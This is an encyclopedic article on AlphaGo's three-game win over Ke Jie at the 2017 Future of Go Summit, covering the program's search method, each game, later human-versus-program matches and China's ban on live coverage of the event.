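# The 2017 Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen: AlphaGo versus Ke Jie

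## How Ke Jie came to play AlphaGo in Wuzhen

The Future of Go Summit was held from 23 to 27 May 2017 in Wuzhen, an old canal town in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. The main event was a three-game match of the board game Go between Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese professional who then topped the world rankings, and AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company. AlphaGo won all three games. The Chinese authorities stopped live coverage of the match inside the country. Later writers have often credited AlphaGo's victories with prompting China's national AI plan, which was published two months after the match.

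### The game

Go, or weiqi in Chinese, began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black going first. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them by filling every empty point next to them. Demis Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, writes in *AlphaGo* that players score by capturing stones or surrounding "empty space to make points of territory". Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

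Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points called komi. In AlphaGo's 2016 match in Seoul, the komi was 7.5 points, according to Wikipedia, so Black had to finish at least eight points ahead on the board to win. The half point rules out a draw and makes half a point the smallest possible losing margin.

Professionals hold ranks from 1 dan up to 9 dan. A weaker player may put extra stones on the board before a game against a stronger one, and the number of these handicap stones roughly measures the gap in strength between the players.

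Go has short rules but an enormous number of possible games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170, with roughly 250 moves to choose from at each turn. Two moves by each side give 250^4 sequences, or almost four billion. A chess program can stop its search after some moves and score the position with a formula that experts wrote by hand. Such formulas failed in Go because a stone's value depends on the position across the whole board.

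### How AlphaGo chooses a move

DeepMind replaced the hand-written formula with neural networks, functions whose many internal numbers a computer adjusts during training. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds. A "policy network" takes in a board position and gives each possible move a probability, so the program can concentrate on a few good candidates out of 250. A "value network" takes in a position and estimates the chance of winning from there, so the program need not play every line to the end.

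A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. From the position on the board, AlphaGo runs a great many simulated lines of play. At each step in a line it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimated chance of winning in the simulations that have tried the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. At first the second term dominates, and the search favors moves to which the policy network gives a high probability. As n grows, that term shrinks, and the search keeps trying a move only if its Q is high.

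When a line reaches a position the search has not yet examined, the value network estimates the chance of winning from there. The early versions of AlphaGo also used a third, faster network to play the game out from that position and mixed the result into the estimate, as *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. The program then updates Q for every move along the line and starts the next simulation. When it has searched long enough, it plays the move the simulations tried most often.

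This selectivity greatly reduces the number of moves AlphaGo has to examine. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, told an audience in Wuzhen that the version in Seoul examined about 100,000 moves a second and looked up to 50 moves ahead. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 100 million a second. Andy Okun included both figures in his report on the talk for the American Go E-Journal.

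According to *Learning to Play*, the original policy network first learned to predict human players' next moves from 160,000 games by strong players, containing 28 million positions. It then improved by playing against itself, with training that made the winning side's moves more likely. The value network learned to predict the winners of these self-play games.

This procedure counts a win by half a point exactly as much as a win by thirty. Hassabis said after the first game in Wuzhen that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, as Engadget reported in a passage carried by Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player*. If one move wins by about twenty points in 90 per cent of continuations and another wins by half a point in 95 per cent, AlphaGo plays the second. A narrow score against it is therefore weak evidence of a close game.

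### From Seoul to Wuzhen

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean player with 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul, losing only the fourth game. The program received an honorary 9-dan rank, though Lee maintained that it was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). DeepMind later called this version AlphaGo Lee.

Ke Jie was 18 at the time and ranked first in the world. He had turned professional in 2008, won two major international titles in 2015, and beaten Lee in eight of their ten games. He wrote of AlphaGo on social media, "It may defeat Lee Sedol, but not me" (translated in Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point*, 2017). Chinese internet users quoted the line back at him when he played in Wuzhen.

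His other remarks from the same week were much more careful. After Lee's first defeat, Ke admitted that he had expected Lee to win 5–0 and had underestimated the program. He put his own chances against it at 60 per cent and said AlphaGo might beat every human within a few years or "even a few months", according to SHINE's *AlphaGo can't beat me, says Chinese Go grandmaster Ke Jie*. After the Seoul match, he still thought he could win, but told reporters his chances were shrinking because the program kept learning.

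DeepMind wanted the match. Hassabis said he was willing to invite Ke, and a DeepMind researcher, Raia Hadsell, asked on Facebook, "Up for a match, Ke Jie?" China Daily's *Top Go player ponders AlphaGo matchup* (2016) noted that a ranking of human professionals had by then placed AlphaGo second in the world, behind Ke. Sixth Tone reported that Ke at first declined.

Ke first played AlphaGo online, before any official match. On 29 December 2016, an account named Magister, soon renamed Master, began playing professionals on the Asian Go server Tygem, about ten games a day. It later moved to a second server, FoxGo. Gu Li, a former world champion, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to the first person to beat it, but nobody did. On 4 January 2017, with the account's record at 60 wins and no losses, Hassabis confirmed that Master was an updated AlphaGo. Morris (2017) reported the result in Fortune.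 Three of the 60 wins were over Ke, who had learned in advance that Master was AlphaGo.

Nearly all of those games were fast, with 20 or 30 seconds a move once a player's small allowance of time, if any, had run out. Professionals play better when they have hours to think, so the online streak did not show how Ke would do at a normal pace. Few of his colleagues were hopeful. Gu Li gave him a 10 per cent chance of winning even a single game, and Ke himself said only that he did not expect to win easily.

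The company announced the match on 10 April 2017. It was part of an event that DeepMind's *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* called "a five-day festival of Go and artificial intelligence".

### The version that played

AlphaGo Master, the version behind the online account, played in Wuzhen. AlphaGo Lee had needed 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks, spread over many machines. Master ran on one machine with four TPUs, according to a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). Okun, reporting from Wuzhen, wrote that the program used a single TPU, as did Google (2017) in its Chinese account of the talk. The chart is later and more detailed, so four is the better figure. Silver estimated that Master used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation.

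DeepMind's October 2017 paper in the journal Nature gave Master an Elo rating of 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee one of 3,739. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. For a gap of d points, the stronger side's expected share of the wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The gap here is 1,119 points. Dividing by 400 gives about 2.8, and 10^2.8 is roughly 630, so Master's expected score is 630/631, or 99.8 per cent. AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1, would be expected to win about one game in 630 against Master. The formula fits DeepMind's results well at smaller gaps. AlphaGo Zero, a later version rated 5,185, won 89 of 100 games against Master, and the formula predicts 87.

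The figure of 99.8 per cent applies to two programs and is not an estimate of Ke's chances. A few days before the human ranking placed AlphaGo second in March 2016, it had given the program 3,533 points, about 200 fewer than DeepMind later gave the same version. The two scales may not be comparable.

Silver's other comparison drew more attention in Wuzhen. He said that Master was "three stones stronger" than AlphaGo Lee, meaning that it could give the older program three handicap stones and still play it evenly. AlphaGo Lee could give three stones to the 2015 version, which could give four to the best earlier Go software. Silver warned that this scale did not necessarily apply to games against people. If it did, Master could have given three stones to a player of Lee Sedol's class, an enormous handicap between professionals. Professionals at the summit gave Okun a reason the scale might not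 apply, which follows from how the program picks its moves. AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may lose much of its lead, while a strong human with the same stones might keep more of it.

News reports often described Master as a program that had learned Go without human games. The idea seems to have come from DeepMind's descriptions of the training. According to Okun, Silver told the forum that both of Master's networks had trained on games that earlier versions of AlphaGo had played against themselves, because those games were by then the best data available. DeepMind (2017) wrote in its closing post from the summit that AlphaGo had "become its own teacher" since the match with Lee. Wired wrote more cautiously that the new design learned "almost entirely" from self-play, in a passage reprinted in the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo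 Commentaries* (2017).

But the earlier versions had started from human games, so even on Silver's account the chain of versions began with human play. In October Silver and Hassabis wrote that the versions before AlphaGo Zero "initially trained on thousands of human amateur and professional games". They did not name Master in that sentence, but they counted it among the versions AlphaGo Zero had overtaken and presented starting from random play as what set AlphaGo Zero apart. Master's own training therefore most likely began from human games too. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from only the rules, came later and never played in Wuzhen.

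### The summit

Google organised the event with the Chinese Go Association and the Zhejiang Provincial Sports Bureau. Wuzhen is about two hours' drive from Shanghai, and the technology industry already knew it as the site of China's annual internet conference. The winner of the match would receive $1.5 million, and Ke would receive $300,000 if he lost. DeepMind added two less serious games to the programme. In one, professionals played alongside AlphaGo, and in the other they consulted one another while playing against it.

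| Date | Event | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| 23, 25 and 27 May | Ke Jie against AlphaGo, one game each day | 3 hours a side, then five 60-second periods |
| 24 May | Forum on the future of AI | |
| 26 May, morning | Pair Go: Gu Li and Lian Xiao, each with AlphaGo as a partner | 1 hour a side, then one 60-second period |
| 26 May, afternoon | Team Go: five Chinese professionals together against AlphaGo | 2.5 hours a side, then three 60-second periods |

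The periods are overtime. A player who has used up the main allowance must make each move within 60 seconds or lose a period. Three hours a side gave Ke the long thinking time that the online games had lacked.

The forum on 24 May had little to do with Go beyond the talks by Hassabis and Silver. According to Google, Eric Schmidt, the chairman of its parent company Alphabet, discussed machine learning with the head of the Chinese business-media group Yicai. Other speakers presented Google's work on translation, eye-disease diagnosis and TensorFlow, its free software for building neural networks. Li Jia, who led research and development for Google's cloud AI business, said the company was looking for AI specialists to join its engineers in Beijing and Shanghai. The Chinese guests included professors from Zhejiang University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and managers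 from the carmaker Geely and the image-recognition company Megvii.

Google had closed its Chinese search site in 2010 after refusing to censor results as Beijing required, and in 2017 China still blocked its search engine and YouTube. Schmidt and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had visited China since the closure, and Caixin Global's *Kasparov-IBM Rivalry Reboots as Google Eyes Global Go Title* cited reports of talks with the Chinese games company NetEase about bringing back Google's app store. Journalists called the summit part of a "charm offensive", and a Reuters story published by Fortune as *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017) described the match as a bridge-building exercise by a company that hoped to get back into China.

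## The five games, Ke Jie's remarks and AlphaGo's retirement

AlphaGo won all four games that people played against it in Wuzhen. In the other game, the pair game, each side had a copy of the program as a partner. In March 2016 Ke had boasted "它赢不了我" ("it can't beat me"), according to the Chinese magazine 新民周刊, but he had since lowered his expectations. On the eve of the match he wrote in a letter posted online that the future belonged to AI.

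| Date | Game | Black | White | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May | Game 1 | Ke Jie | AlphaGo | 289 | AlphaGo won by half a point |
| 25 May | Game 2 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | 155 | Ke resigned |
| 26 May, morning | Pair game | Gu Li and AlphaGo | Lian Xiao and AlphaGo | 220 | Black resigned |
| 26 May, afternoon | Team game | Five professionals | AlphaGo | 254 | The team resigned |
| 27 May | Game 3 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | 209 | Ke resigned |

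### Game 1: a loss by half a point

Ke played his first stone on a conventional corner point and his second on the 3-3 point of another corner, the intersection on the third line from both edges. A stone there secures the corner quickly but has little influence on the rest of the board, and professionals seldom opened that way. AlphaGo favoured the point, and Hassabis and Silver (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo's next move* that Ke "was playing it at its own game". On move 7 he played on another 3-3 point, diagonally beneath a white stone in the lower right.

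The game lasted about four and a half hours. The South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo vanquishes world’s top Go player, marking AI’s superiority over human mind* mentions several surprising moves by AlphaGo but no single turning point. Afterwards Ke said the program was "like God", which English-language reports also rendered as "a god of Go".

Under Chinese rules, a player's score is the number of stones they have on the board plus the empty points those stones surround. The board has 361 points and the komi is 7.5. A half-point win for White therefore works out as 184 points for Ke and 177 for AlphaGo:

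184 − (177 + 7.5) = −0.5

Chinese reports usually call this a loss by a quarter of a stone, because they compare Black's 184 with the 184.25 that would balance the komi. If Ke had gained one of AlphaGo's points, the count would have been 185 to 176 and he would have won by 1.5 points.

Ke's half-point loss in game 1 makes the game look closer than it was, because AlphaGo readily gave up points for safety once it was ahead. Hassabis's comments on game 2, which Ke resigned, also suggest that game 1 had not been especially close. He said that nobody had ever played Master as closely as Ke did in the first 100 moves of game 2, and this comparison included game 1, which was already over.

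### Game 2: the closest anyone had come

About an hour into the game on 25 May, Hassabis tweeted that Ke was playing perfectly by AlphaGo's evaluation. At the news conference, he said that AlphaGo "thought that Ke Jie played perfectly" for the first 50 moves and that the game stayed exceptionally close for roughly the first 100, according to an Associated Press story carried by the Macau Daily Times (2017).

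"Perfectly" presumably means that Ke's moves did not raise the program's estimate of its own chance of winning. AlphaGo's networks produced that estimate, and they could be wrong about a position. The comparison with earlier opponents is also weaker than it sounds, since nearly everyone else who had faced Master had played it in the fast online games.

By the middle of the game, seven groups of stones on the left and lower sides depended on one another, and none was safe. There was also a ko, a position where the players could take turns recapturing a single stone forever, so the rules forbid retaking it at once. A player who wants to retake the stone must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. According to the American Go Association, whose report drew on DeepMind's commentary, Ke was prepared to give up the ko and two of his groups to capture two of AlphaGo's in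 the upper left.

AlphaGo ended the ko at move 137 by connecting its stones. This let Ke make large gains in the lower left, but AlphaGo took more in the lower right. Ke could not capture the whole upper left and resigned after move 155.

"I could feel my heart thumping," Ke said afterwards. He thought he had been very close to winning in the middle of the game, and said the excitement then led him into "stupid moves", which he called perhaps the weakest part of human beings. Hassabis said that Ke had kept the game close, but not that AlphaGo had ever rated him as the favourite. Ke described the new version of AlphaGo as "100 percent perfection".

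### Game 3: Ke takes White

The two sides had agreed after game 2 that Ke would take White again. AlphaGo placed its first stone in the lower right corner, as it had two days earlier. CGTN's *Glorious still is Ke Jie despite 0-3 loss to AlphaGo* called the move "impolite", because Chinese teachers tell beginners to start in the upper right.

Ke fell behind early. About an hour after the start, Nie Weiping, a celebrated player and vice president of the Chinese Weiqi Association, said he thought Black had already won. He saw no meaning in the match and compared it to a race between a car and a plane.

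Ke then recovered some ground, and the margin was small when the endgame began. The players fought over the last open area, along the top edge, and AlphaGo let Ke have territory there to keep the position stable. AlphaGo had made the same exchange of points for safety in game 1, which is why that game's score is misleading. According to the International Go Federation's *The Curtain comes down on Ke jie-AlphaGo Match*, AlphaGo had been in full control throughout. At move 209 Ke put two stones on the board, a customary sign of resignation. He had about 32 minutes of his three hours left, and AlphaGo had about an hour and a half.

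Ke wept after the game. The South China Morning Post quoted him calling AlphaGo "perfect, flawless, without any emotions", while CGTN's translation had "flawless, merciless". "Without any emotions" and "merciless" probably translate the same Chinese word, perhaps *wuqing* (无情), which can mean "unfeeling" or "merciless". Ke called his opening "horrible" and said he did not expect to catch up with the program in his lifetime. He also said he had wanted too much to play well and had made moves he regretted.

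### The pair game and the team game

The day before, AlphaGo had played with and against other Chinese professionals. In the pair game, Gu Li and Lian Xiao, who held two of China's main titles, each alternated moves with a copy of AlphaGo. Gu Li played first for Black, then Lian for White, then Black's AlphaGo, then White's.

AlphaGo resigns when its estimated chance of winning falls below a set level. After move 198, Gu Li's AlphaGo partner was due to play and proposed resigning. Gu Li refused, and the game went on for another 22 moves before Black resigned anyway. Because AlphaGo played on both sides, the result didn't show how people compare with machines, but the game gave professionals an unusual chance to try out ideas alongside the program. Silver compared the four players to painters sharing a canvas.

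In the team game, a more direct test, five world champions (Chen Yaoye, Zhou Ruiyang, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Tang Weixing) played Black against AlphaGo and discussed their moves with each other. Ke followed the game with other professionals in a separate room. After move 58 he suggested where AlphaGo might play next, and his colleagues teased him until it played there. By move 64, Tan Xiao, another professional, thought Black would find it hard to win. The team held out until move 254.

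The excitement that Ke blamed for his loss in game 2 was probably only a small part of the cause. Five champions who check one another's ideas should make fewer mistakes out of excitement than one player alone, yet they lost too. However, the team may not have played at full strength, because it treated the game light-heartedly and had to fit its discussions into two and a half hours.

### AlphaGo's retirement

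On 27 May, after Ke's third loss, Hassabis and Silver announced that AlphaGo would play no more matches. They called the week's games "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program", because it had faced the world's best players in the country where Go began. The research team would work next on general algorithms that might help scientists find cures for diseases, reduce energy consumption or invent new materials.

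At the closing ceremony the Chinese Go Association gave AlphaGo an honorary professional 9-dan title, the same rank as Ke. Reuters' *Google's AlphaGo beats Chinese Go master with third straight win* (2017) also reported that Ke would probably not play the program again.

The announcement did not mention that DeepMind already had a newer program. Nature had received the company's paper on AlphaGo Zero on 7 April, three days before DeepMind announced the match with Ke, so some form of AlphaGo Zero existed when he played Master. Its strength at that point is less certain, because researchers often add results to a paper after submitting it.

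Hassabis and Silver promised "one final academic paper" on improvements to AlphaGo's efficiency and its use on other problems. The American Go Association expected it to describe Master, but the paper Nature published in October was about AlphaGo Zero. This version had one network in place of the earlier policy and value networks, and it no longer used a fast network to play games out to the end.

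AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself. At each move, it ran a tree search, which usually found a better move than its network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search found and the game's eventual winner. The improved network made later searches stronger, and the cycle repeated over millions of games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, and after 40 days it had overtaken Master.

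As a farewell gift to Go players, DeepMind offered 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself at full-length time limits. It published ten immediately and promised ten more each day. Shi Yue, who saw some of them in Wuzhen, said they were how he imagined "games from far in the future". Ke looked through the first ten and found them hard to understand.

DeepMind also promised a teaching tool that would show AlphaGo's analysis of positions, and Ke agreed to study his three games with the company. The tool appeared in December 2017 as AlphaGo Teach, a website that gave AlphaGo's estimated winning chances for thousands of opening sequences. The American Go Association reported that Hassabis did not plan to release AlphaGo itself widely but was happy for others to use the research. He said Tencent's Fine Art and Japan's DeepZenGo had already reached about 9-dan level with similar methods.

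### Later matches between people and programs

After AlphaGo retired, professionals who wanted to test themselves against a machine had to play other programs, and they began to take handicap stones. In December 2019 Lee Sedol ended his career with three games against HanDol, a South Korean program. He won the first with a two-stone handicap and lost the other two, according to The Korea Times (2021). He played programs again in retirement, and the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes him recalling that he lost even with two stones.

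The most prominent recent contest took place in Seoul in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, then ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo, a leading open-source program. He took Black with a two-stone handicap in every game and won the series 2–1.

The conditions also favoured Shin in other ways. He had five hours and a 30-second overtime period, whereas KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo ran on four consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Shin could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind on the board or had lost a large group.

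He lost the opening game on 17 July. KataGo's first moves upset his preparation so badly that he thought of asking for a restart. He then made a slight mistake at move 90, which KataGo exploited at once. He resigned after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026).

Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points. He chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The game lasted nearly five hours and made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). In the deciding game on 21 July, he again avoided a general fight, built a large area from the top into the centre, and won by 11.5 points in 221 moves, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026).

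The handicap was large compared with those margins. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) valued two stones at about 17 points. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) put Shin's lead at the start of the last game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99 per cent. On these figures, KataGo made up 12 to 14 points in the second game and about six or seven in the third. These margins are more informative than AlphaGo's because KataGo estimates the score as well as its chance of winning, and tries to increase its lead.

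Shin's wins still surprised people in the Go world, most of whom had thought a single win would be a success. Before the series, he had said that he had never won a practice game against AI with a two-stone handicap and needed three stones to have a chance. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the series and his practice record suggest that KataGo was about two or three stones stronger than the best human player under these conditions.

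### Ke's claim that he could have won

A month after Shin's victory, Ke said in a livestream that he too could have beaten AlphaGo if he had known of a weakness that researchers later found in Go programs. "装弱智就能赢," he said, roughly "act stupid and you can win". The Chinese outlet 三言财经, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reported this alongside two of his earlier remarks, "它太完美了，没有任何的缺陷" ("it is too perfect, without any flaw") and that he would have little confidence even with three handicap stones.

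Ke explained that researchers had used a very weak program to attack strong ones and that people had then learned to do the same. The attacker plays chaotic moves, the strong program responds to them, and its position gradually collapses. He said the method could work even if the attacker gave the program nine stones. He also admitted that it won by exploiting a bug rather than through real playing strength.

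Computer scientists have confirmed the weakness by training programs specifically to beat KataGo. These programs won most of their games against it, even though ordinary amateurs could beat them. A strong amateur later used the same approach by hand. The weakness probably exists because neural networks can badly misjudge positions unlike those in their training games. The tree search relies on the networks to decide which moves to examine, so it may miss the danger until it is too late.

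AlphaGo Master combined neural networks with tree search in much the same way, so it may have had a similar weakness. AlphaGo Lee did have blind spots. In the one game it lost in Seoul, it made a string of elementary mistakes after Lee Sedol's unexpected 78th move. But Lee's move was brilliant, unlike the deliberately bad play Ke described, and Master was a much stronger program.

Nobody has tried the method on Master. Ke would also have had to know about it in May 2017, years before researchers found it. They found it by training an attacking program over a great many games, while Ke had only three games against AlphaGo.

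## The ban on live coverage in China

Most people in China could not watch Ke play live. Chinese broadcasters had planned to show the match but dropped their plans in the last days before it, apparently on orders from the authorities. The evidence for those orders is a leaked text, anonymous accounts from journalists, and reports from Wuzhen about broadcasts that vanished.

### The orders

The most detailed evidence of the ban is a notice to Chinese media, published in translation by China Digital Times, a website that collects censorship orders. International Business Times' *Why did China censor DeepMind AlphaGo's match against 19-year-old world Go champion* quoted it at length. Under the notice, "no website, without exception, may carry a live stream" of the match, and any site that had announced one had to withdraw it. The notice also banned live coverage "in any form", including text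 commentary, photography, video and "self-media accounts", a Chinese term for the channels that individuals and small publishers run on social media. Websites and apps could not send alerts about "the course or result of the match".

Nothing in the quoted text stopped a newspaper from reporting the result afterwards, and nothing in it concerned Google.

The notice is unsigned. The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark* attributed it to the Chinese government, while Quartz more cautiously reported that the notice's source could not be identified. The missing name is weak evidence against the notice's authenticity, because China Digital Times sometimes removed such names itself. When it published orders on other subjects that November, it said it had left out the issuing body to protect its source (China Digital Times, 2017). Without a name, there is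 no way to tell whether the notice came from national propaganda officials, the internet regulator or a provincial office.

Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that the authorities had orally ordered their organisations not to broadcast the event live. One said his publication was not to mention Google at all. Another said their publication could name Google but could not write about its products. A video editor at a live-streaming platform in Shanghai also told Quartz that her company had already sent a team to Wuzhen and called it back after receiving the ban on 19 May, four days before the first game.

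These accounts are anonymous and differ on the rules about Google, but they agree with the notice about the ban. The Shanghai company also did what the notice required of anyone who had already planned a stream. This evidence makes it very likely that the ban was real and the notice was genuine. The evidence for the limits on naming Google is weaker, since only two people described them to Quartz.

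State television had also planned to broadcast the match. In the Go forum discussion *AlphaGo at the Future of Go Summit*, a fan in Hong Kong (2017) posted a picture, captured on 10 May, that viewers were likely to see during the live broadcast on China Central Television (CCTV). Wired reported that state media promoted their coverage for weeks and then pulled out two days before the first game. Its story, which GotchaMobi reposted as *Google Unleashes AlphaGo in China*, relied on two anonymous sources involved in the event.

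### What people in China could see

Neither CCTV nor the video site Youku broadcast the first game, Sixth Tone reported that day. Google streamed it on YouTube, which China already blocked. Mainland viewers could reach YouTube only with a virtual private network, a service that gets around the national filters, and Beijing was cracking down on those services, according to *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (McDonald, 2017).

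Reports conflict on whether any Chinese site showed live video. According to Wired, Chinese internet providers cut off other Chinese-language broadcasts about half an hour into the game. An Associated Press story in the Macau Daily Times said that none of China's dozens of video sites carried the games live. Both reports could be true if the broadcasts that were cut off were Google's own, but Wired's next story, reposted by GotchaMobi as *Google’s AlphaGo Continues Dominance With Second Win in China*, attributed them to local media. Either way, Chinese viewers had no domestic live video for most of the game.

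Viewers in China could still follow the moves because Bilibili and several other streaming sites copied each one onto their own boards in real time. A diagram of the stones shows the whole game in Go, so viewers missed only the sight of the players and the hall. The boards appear to have broken a ban on live coverage "in any form", so the censors either overlooked or tolerated them.

By the following night Youku had a recording of game 1. Newspapers and websites also reported the result, though McDonald found their reports brief and wrote that none mentioned Google. But on the afternoon of the game, the Shanghai news site Kankanews published a long explainer that credited AlphaGo to Google's DeepMind and discussed Google's TensorFlow software. Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet in Shanghai, also named Google. The limits the two journalists described therefore either did not apply everywhere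 or were not always obeyed.

Spectators in the Wuzhen hall watched the match live. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) describes gasps in the commentary room when Ke played his 3-3 point on move 7. Public discussion of AlphaGo also continued at an AI conference in Guiyang during the summit, where Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, called the program's development meaningless. He said that the point of Go was to wait for an opponent's mistakes and that AlphaGo made none.

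International Business Times wrongly wrote that "no one in the country was able to watch it happen", though the same article later mentions the boards on bilibili. Newsweek (2019) made the opposite mistake when it described Ke losing "with most of China watching".

Chinese fans used the social network Weibo to complain about the ban. Quartz quoted one blogger who could not understand "why a game held in China cannot be broadcast in China". In *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again*, AFP (2017) quoted a user who wrote, "I just lost my chance to witness such a historic moment." Another asked whether politics had become so dangerous that the media could no longer cover something the public cared about. Foreign reporters selected these few posts, so the posts do not show how common the anger was.

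### The audience for the 2016 match

Chinese fans had good reason to expect live coverage. Television networks in China had broadcast AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol live the year before, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Xinmin Weekly (2026) reported that Ke gave live commentary on that match. After Lee's third defeat, CCTV's main evening news reported that the human side had lost, according to the Zhengzhou Evening News (2016).

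Sources give two very different figures for the size of the Chinese audience. The lower one, 60 million, comes from a tweet Hassabis posted on 10 March 2016, which appears in Engadget's *Google's Deepmind AI beats Go world champion for a second time* (2016). He wrote that he had "just been told" that this many people in China had watched the first game online, and he put the worldwide audience, including television, at more than 100 million.

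The 60 million figure therefore covers one game and excludes Chinese television. Later reports, including McDonald's, often gave it as the audience for the whole match. After the last game Google said only that "tens of millions" had watched live streams in China, and neither Google nor Hassabis explained how the viewers were counted. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* gives a peak YouTube audience of 99,896 for the first game. That is the number watching at one moment, whereas the 60 million presumably includes everyone who opened a stream at any time. China had about 730 million internet users at the end of 2016, so 60 million would be roughly one in twelve of them.

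The higher figure is 280 million. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, wrote in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that the five games "drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers", but gave no source in that passage. The World of Chinese had already published the number in July 2017, also without a source. It reported 280 million "live viewers" and did not limit them to China. The magazine also tied the number to a single surprising move by AlphaGo in the third game, although Google's account places that move in the second.

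Kai-Fu Lee's figure of 280 million viewers in China is hard to reconcile with other totals. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AlphaGo* gives a worldwide audience of over 200 million, which is compatible with Lee's figure only as a very loose minimum. The 280 million may be the sum of the audiences for all five games, which would count a person who watched every game five times. That would average 56 million a game, close to the 60 million Hassabis reported for the first. Television viewers could also account for the difference. Neither explanation is documented, so the 60 million is the safer figure, but only for online viewers of game 1.

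No reliable figure is available for the Chinese audience in 2017. Without live television or video sites, it was almost certainly much smaller.

### Possible reasons for the ban

The authorities gave no reason. Censorship orders are officially secret in China, and the State Council Information Office, which oversees government communications, did not answer a question from Quartz. Google declined to comment to Wired. Hassabis told a reporter in Wuzhen that he knew nothing about a ban.

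Many Chinese internet users suspected that the ban was because of Google. AFP noted that the company's logos were clearly visible on the live stream, which was awkward because China blocked most of its services. The reported limits on naming Google and its products are the best evidence for this explanation, because they have nothing to do with Go or Ke. It would also explain the virtual boards, which showed the moves without the logos.

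Google's services were also blocked in 2016, yet Chinese television showed a match called the Google DeepMind Challenge Match. Caixin Global wrote openly about Google's plans for the contest with Ke as recently as April 2017. But in 2017 Google was hosting the event inside China, and Schmidt gave a speech before the first game. Live coverage would have given Google several days of publicity in a country where it could hardly reach the public otherwise.

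National pride is another possible motive. A Guardian story in The Irish Times suggested that the government feared Ke would lose by more than the half point he did. Clay Shirky, a professor at New York University Shanghai, told The New York Times that Google's success at something special to China "threatens the specialness of the culture", as quoted by International Business Times. Pride would explain the ban on alerts about the result and the contrast with 2016, when the loser was South Korean, but not the restrictions on naming Google. The Chinese press had also prepared its readers for a defeat. According to The World of Chinese, a Shaanxi newspaper published Gu Li's low estimate of Ke's chances.

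Neither motive explains why the authorities let the event go ahead and then restricted coverage so late. The bodies that hosted the event may have disagreed with those that censored the coverage. The Go association and the provincial sports bureau were co-hosts, and Fox Business' *Google Goes to China, Making Play for Talent and Attention* reported that Google had worked with the provincial government. People familiar with the streaming plans said that broadcasters had dropped the plans at the last minute, for unclear reasons. Chinese officials watched the first game in the hall, according to a Reuters report in Fortune. The next day's forum, where the head of Yicai spoke with Schmidt, also went ahead.

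A disagreement of this kind would explain the sudden reversal, but nobody has produced direct evidence of one, and it would not explain what the censors objected to. The summit took place in the hall that houses the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, convenes every year, so the regulator probably knew about the summit. It is also possible that a single authority wanted Google's scientists to visit but did not want the public to see much of Google.

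A late decision to limit Google's publicity fits more of these facts than the other explanations do. Concern about Ke's defeat may have contributed, and the evidence does not rule out that it mattered more.

### Google's return to China

The ban undercut much of the purpose of Google's trip. Wired judged that the summit was not necessarily the success the company had hoped for, because it was meant to raise Google's profile in a market where it had offered no online services since 2010. Google did meet officials and potential recruits. It already had more than 500 staff in Beijing and Shanghai and still sold advertising in China, according to Fox Business. It had recently brought its Translate app to Chinese users, and a person familiar with its thinking said it hoped to slowly add more Android apps over the following year.

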